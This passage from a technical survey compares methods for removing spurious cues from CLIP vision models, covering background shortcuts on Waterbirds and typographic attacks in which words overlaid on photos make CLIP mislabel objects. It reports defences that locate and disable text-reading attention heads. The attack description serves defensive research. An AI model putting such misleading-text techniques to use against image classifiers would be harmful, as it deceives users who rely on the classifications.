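z + (z · u / u · u) u

Adding this last term doubles the part of z that lies along u, whereas erasure would remove that part. Worst-group accuracy rose by 21 to 30 points across three encoders, and average accuracy also rose.

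When Yeo and colleagues tested the two parts separately, strengthening the bird heads helped substantially more than replacing the shortcut heads with their averages, so most of that gain does not come from removing the background cue. Applying both parts to random heads did poorly, so the choice of heads mattered. The experiment is therefore good evidence that they found heads relevant to the task, but weaker evidence that the background heads explain most of CLIP's errors.

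Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, left the encoder alone and edited its output. They wrote each image vector as a weighted sum of 50 concept directions,

v ≈ z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + z₅₀y₅₀

and rotated the directions so that each picture has a few large weights and many small ones, which makes the concepts easier to name. To remove the background, they dropped the terms for background concepts and rebuilt the vector from the rest. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 38.1% to 60.7%. The paper's "22.6% increase" is therefore a gain of 22.6 percentage points.

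Rebuilding the vectors from all 50 concepts gave 39.0%, so compression alone explains almost none of the gain. Zhao and colleagues also compared the vectors with randomly rotated copies to test whether the directions could be noise. Vectors for ImageNet pictures had clearly more structure than the copies, but vectors for pictures of random noise did not. On CelebA, however, removing concepts raised worst-group accuracy only from 74.2% to 75.1%, and rebuilding from all the concepts without removing any already gave 74.9%.

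Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, worked from the model's weights and used no pictures to find the cue. An attention head multiplies what it reads by a fixed matrix W before writing the result. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate channels:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Channel i reads along the direction u_i, writes along v_i and has strength σ_i. The researchers described each writing direction with a few words from a large vocabulary. One head in the last layer had a channel described by phrases such as "scarlet reds" and "red telephone", and another head had one about winter. A language model then picked out the channels that concerned background, and the researchers set their strengths to zero. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Zeroing the same number of random channels instead lowered it from 47.9% to 45.1%.

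| What the method removes | Encoder | What it needs to find the cue | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features (Joseph and colleagues) | ViT-B/32 | Pictures labelled by background | 22.4% → 24.6% | 68.8% → 72.0% |
| Heads, with others strengthened (Yeo and colleagues) | ViT-L/14 | Development pictures labelled by bird and background | 44.5% → 74.6% | 72.3% → 84.1% |
| Concepts (Zhao and colleagues) | ViT-B/32 | Text descriptions of birds and backgrounds | 38.1% → 60.7% | 84.8% → 89.6% |
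| Channels within heads (Gentile and colleagues) | ViT-L/14 | A language model's choice of background concepts | 47.9% → 70.6% | 73.5% → 82.7% |

The gains can't be used to rank the methods, because the studies start from different baselines. Even the two with ViT-B/32 encoders have starting worst-group accuracies almost 16 points apart, so they must differ in the version of CLIP, the wording of the classes or some other part of the procedure. Comparisons within a study are safer. Gentile and colleagues compared their method, which removes single channels, with TextSpan, an older method that describes each head in words so that someone can choose which heads to switch off. TextSpan reached 68.0%, only slightly below their result.

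The need for labels is also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. Yeo and colleagues replaced the human background labels with CLIP's predictions. This worked about as well with the two larger encoders, but with ViT-B/16 it lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 61.8%. The methods that need no labelled pictures still need someone to decide that background is the problem, so none of the four would have found an unsuspected cue by itself.

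All four raised average accuracy on Waterbirds, but the cue is misleading in that task. Side effects on other tasks, which SwordBench also examines, need separate tests.

### Words in pictures, from probe to repair

CLIP's tendency to read text in images is a good case for following a bias from diagnosis to debiasing, because researchers can add text to any picture. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which CLIP labels a cat as a goose once the word "Goose" appears across the photograph. CLIP probably learnt to read from captions that repeat the words in their pictures.

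In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) set out to build a defence against such misleading text. They wrote a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, so that every picture had one label for the object and one for the word. At each layer of five CLIP encoders, they trained one probe to predict the object and another to predict the word, using the summary token from which CLIP takes its image vector.

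Accuracy on the object rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy on the word stayed low through the early layers, rose steeply in the second half of the network and passed 99% at the last layer in every encoder. Within a layer, accuracy generally rose after the attention part and fell after the MLP part. This suggested that attention heads in the later layers carry information about the word to the summary token, but it did not show which heads were responsible or whether they caused the errors.

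To find candidates, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and computed, for each head,

text score = attention from the summary token to the text patches / its attention to all patches

summed over the photographs. Most heads in the smallest encoder paid the text no special attention. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy began its steep rise only after the layers that contained them.

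The head with the highest score also responded to text the researchers had not added. When they looked at the ordinary ImageNet pictures whose patches received the most attention from this head, they found watermarks and copyright notices. A linear probe trained to tell the altered pictures from the originals did so perfectly, but it classified many originals that contained real text as "no text". The probe had learnt to detect the artificial lettering, while the head's attention was a less accurate but more general sign of text.

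They then got causal evidence, which the probes could not provide, by changing the heads' attention directly. An attention head moves little information when the summary token attends mostly to itself. Raising that token's attention to itself in the selected heads made CLIP more likely to name the object, and lowering it made CLIP more likely to name the written word.

To build the defence, Hufe and colleagues tested the heads in order of text score and switched off each one whose removal improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one point, or when removing each of ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The final sets contained at most 10.1% of an encoder's heads. The edit removes only these heads' output to the summary token, not their output to the patches.

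The table compares the effect on a ViT-L encoder with results for Defense-Prefix, an earlier defence that trains an extra token placed before the class name in CLIP's text input.

| Test | Unmodified CLIP | Defense-Prefix | Heads switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading words, RTA-100 | 54.4% | 62.2% | 71.0% |
| Misleading words, Disentangling | 50.6% | 82.8% | 60.6% |
| Misleading words, PAINT | 61.8% | 71.8% | 76.4% |
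| Ordinary pictures, ImageNet-100 | 79.8% | 81.7% | 79.5% |
| Ordinary pictures, food | 90.5% | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| Ordinary pictures, aircraft | 36.4% | 32.9% | 34.6% |

The diagnosis passes both parts of the test. Switching off the heads improved accuracy on all three datasets with misleading words, none of which the researchers had used to choose the heads, and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than two points. However, the gain on Disentangling was much smaller than Defense-Prefix's, so some of the influence of words must have remained. With this encoder, both defences lowered accuracy most on aircraft. This may be because words painted on an aircraft help to identify it, although the three largest encoders lost at most 0.4 points on aircraft.

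The defence also worked on a version of CLIP adapted to detect skin cancer. Misleading words had lowered its accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off the selected heads recovered up to 19 points. Accuracy on unaltered images rose in three of the four datasets, possibly because some medical photographs already contained text or marks that misled the model.

Hufe and colleagues point out that the protection may not extend to generative models. Switching off a head's contribution to the summary token removes the cue only from that token. LLaVA, for example, takes in the encoder's patches, with or without the summary token, and the patches still carry the words.

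### Finding the reading heads without class labels

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled pictures to decide which heads to switch off, but Liu and colleagues look for the same heads without class labels. They train a sparse autoencoder variant with a separate encoder for each attention head, so that every feature belongs to one head. For each feature, they collect the pictures that activate it most and compute the average cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors.

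A feature for Siamese cats scores high because its pictures resemble one another, while a feature for a printed word scores low because the word can appear on a lens, a box or a street sign. Heads whose features score unusually low for their layer are therefore likely to be reading heads. A second measure adds text to unlabelled pictures and checks whether the text patches drive a head's features. In the late layers, it picked out mostly the same heads.

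In the selected heads, Liu and colleagues make the summary token attend only to itself. These are average accuracies over five encoders:

| Method | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, by similarity of pictures | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
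| Liu and colleagues, by influence of text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The new methods defend better on two of the three tests and about equally well on PAINT, at a slightly higher cost. The average cost of at most one point also hides a loss of 2.9 points for the largest encoder. To reduce it, Liu and colleagues switch off a head only when its output is unusually large:

(size of the head's output − usual size) / usual spread > θ

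They measure the usual size and spread on pictures without text. With this rule, the largest encoder lost only 0.4 points, and most of the protection remained.

The label-free search requires knowing which bias to look for. A low similarity score could also come from a feature that responds to some other property shared by very different pictures, such as a border or a colour cast. Liu and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign of reading because they were looking for that cue, and the tests with misleading words confirm this interpretation for the heads as a group.

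### Changing the data or training again

Retraining usually corrects more than editing if suitable data exist. Yeo and colleagues compared their edit with JTT ("just train twice"), which trains a classifier, then trains again with more weight on the training examples the first classifier got wrong. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with the ViT-B/16 encoder was similar for the edit (73.3%) and JTT (72.3%). With ViT-H/14, the edit reached 71.3% and JTT 85.7%. Combining the two gave the best results with every encoder, between 86% and 90%.

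If removing the shortcut heads still helps after JTT, JTT did not fully correct the problem. But the combined method also strengthens the bird heads, so this comparison cannot show how much of the extra gain comes from removing the background cue. The classifier JTT produces is also limited to two kinds of bird, whereas an edited CLIP can still be applied to any set of classes.

Editing can also fail where training succeeds. Gentile and colleagues switched off channels related to nudity and violence to make CLIP retrieve safe pictures and captions even for unsafe queries. The share of unsafe text queries that returned the right safe picture in the top ten results rose only from 29.3% to 29.5%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, scored 46.3%, although it started from a different version of CLIP. The channels had convincing names, and the same method worked for backgrounds, so a good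 verbal description of a channel is not enough to show that the model's answer depends on it.

The alternative to switching off the heads involved in reading is to train CLIP only on pictures without text, as Lin and colleagues did. Switching off heads requires no new training of CLIP and reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly, but it leaves the ability to read in the rest of the network, including the patches.

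Retraining has side effects too. The models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures with misleading cues became much worse at ordinary questions. Their accuracy on these questions fell more than CLIP's accuracy on ordinary pictures did after any of the edits described here. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned models were generative and were tested on a much wider range of questions.

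### When the benchmark is the problem

A debiasing method that works on one benchmark may not work on another. Yeo and colleagues used Waterbirds to find shortcut heads in CLIP, then edited those heads and tested the model on CounterAnimal, which has wildlife photographs on common and uncommon backgrounds. Accuracy on the uncommon backgrounds rose by only 0.2 to 1.1 points. Three other debiasing methods, including TextSpan, had improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with two of the three encoders, but they lowered accuracy on CounterAnimal's uncommon backgrounds with every encoder.

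One explanation is that the heads carry the association between birds and backgrounds on Waterbirds but not the associations that matter for polar bears and snow. Another is that background causes only part of CounterAnimal's accuracy gap, as Rubinstein and colleagues found when they cut out the animals, so even a perfect repair for background would leave much of the gap. We can't tell from the small gain whether the diagnosis or the test was poor.

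*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that this kind of disagreement is more widespread. The best methods on one benchmark often performed poorly on another, and some benchmarks did not measure performance meaningfully. The paper recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark that most resembles the problem at hand.

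Researchers disagree on whether some benchmarks contain a bias to correct. Yeo and colleagues left out CelebA because they did not find significant gender bias when they tested unmodified CLIP on it. Joseph and colleagues, who classified gender rather than hair colour, reported a worst-group accuracy 15 points below overall accuracy before debiasing. The same photographs can therefore yield a large gap or hardly any, depending on which attribute the model has to predict and which serves as the cue.

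Social bias scores can also change for reasons other than the social cue. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025), Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues altered features such as colour and background without changing the people in the pictures. Slightly blurring the background or masking a tenth of the objects shifted bias scores by up to 175% for generative models and 43% for CLIP models. A debiasing method that happened to weaken the background could therefore appear to reduce gender bias. Hirota and colleagues advise researchers to report each bias score along with its sensitivity to such features.

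### When removal destroys a useful heuristic

Removing a cue gives it a weight of zero, which is right only if the cue carries no information about the answer. In the earlier example of cows and horses, one model gave the grass a weight of 2 when the correct weight was 1. Removing the grass signal ends the errors caused by the excess weight, but the model then wrongly answers "horse" for an animal on grass whenever appearance favours "horse" by less than 3:1, the odds by which grass favours "cow". It would be better to halve the signal's weight in log-odds, from 2 to 1. In principle, the strengths σ_i in a head's channels could be reduced in this way instead of set to zero.

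How much the new errors matter depends on how often the cue misleads. Suppose that removing the background lowers accuracy from 95% to 85% on matching pictures and raises it from 45% to 75% on mismatched ones. If a share m of pictures is mismatched, average accuracy changes by

30m − 10(1 − m) = 40m − 10 points

Removing the cue raises average accuracy only if more than a quarter of the pictures are mismatched. In a test set where half are mismatched, as in Waterbirds, the average rises by ten points. If only one picture in twenty is mismatched, it falls by eight. A higher average on Waterbirds therefore does not show that an edit would raise accuracy in ordinary use. Someone might still accept the loss to improve accuracy in the worst group, for instance where errors in that group do more harm.

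A model used for many tasks still needs the cue for other questions. Yeo and colleagues tested whether CLIP could still use the cue after debiasing by asking it to classify the background instead of the bird. Removing the shortcut heads they had found for the bird task harmed this ability much less than removing a separate set of background heads. CLIP also remained fairly good at choosing descriptions that combined the two, such as a land bird on the ocean. They conclude that the shortcut heads carry the association between bird and background rather than the background itself. If so, an edit can correct the association while leaving the model able to recognize backgrounds. For gender and occupation, however, the same heads carried both the association and gender, so Yeo and colleagues could not separate the two.

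The ability to read text is harder to give up, because the heads that transmit misleading words also transmit helpful ones. Hufe and colleagues recommend their edited models only where the danger of misleading text outweighs the value of recognising text. A skin-cancer detector probably meets that condition, but a system that must distinguish two brands of medicine in similar boxes does not. Switching heads off only when their output is unusually large does not solve this problem. It preserves accuracy on pictures without text, where the reading heads contribute little, but it still switches them off when a picture contains text that the model might need. Measuring the loss would require pictures in which the printed word is correct and the object is ambiguous without it, such as sealed boxes with labels.
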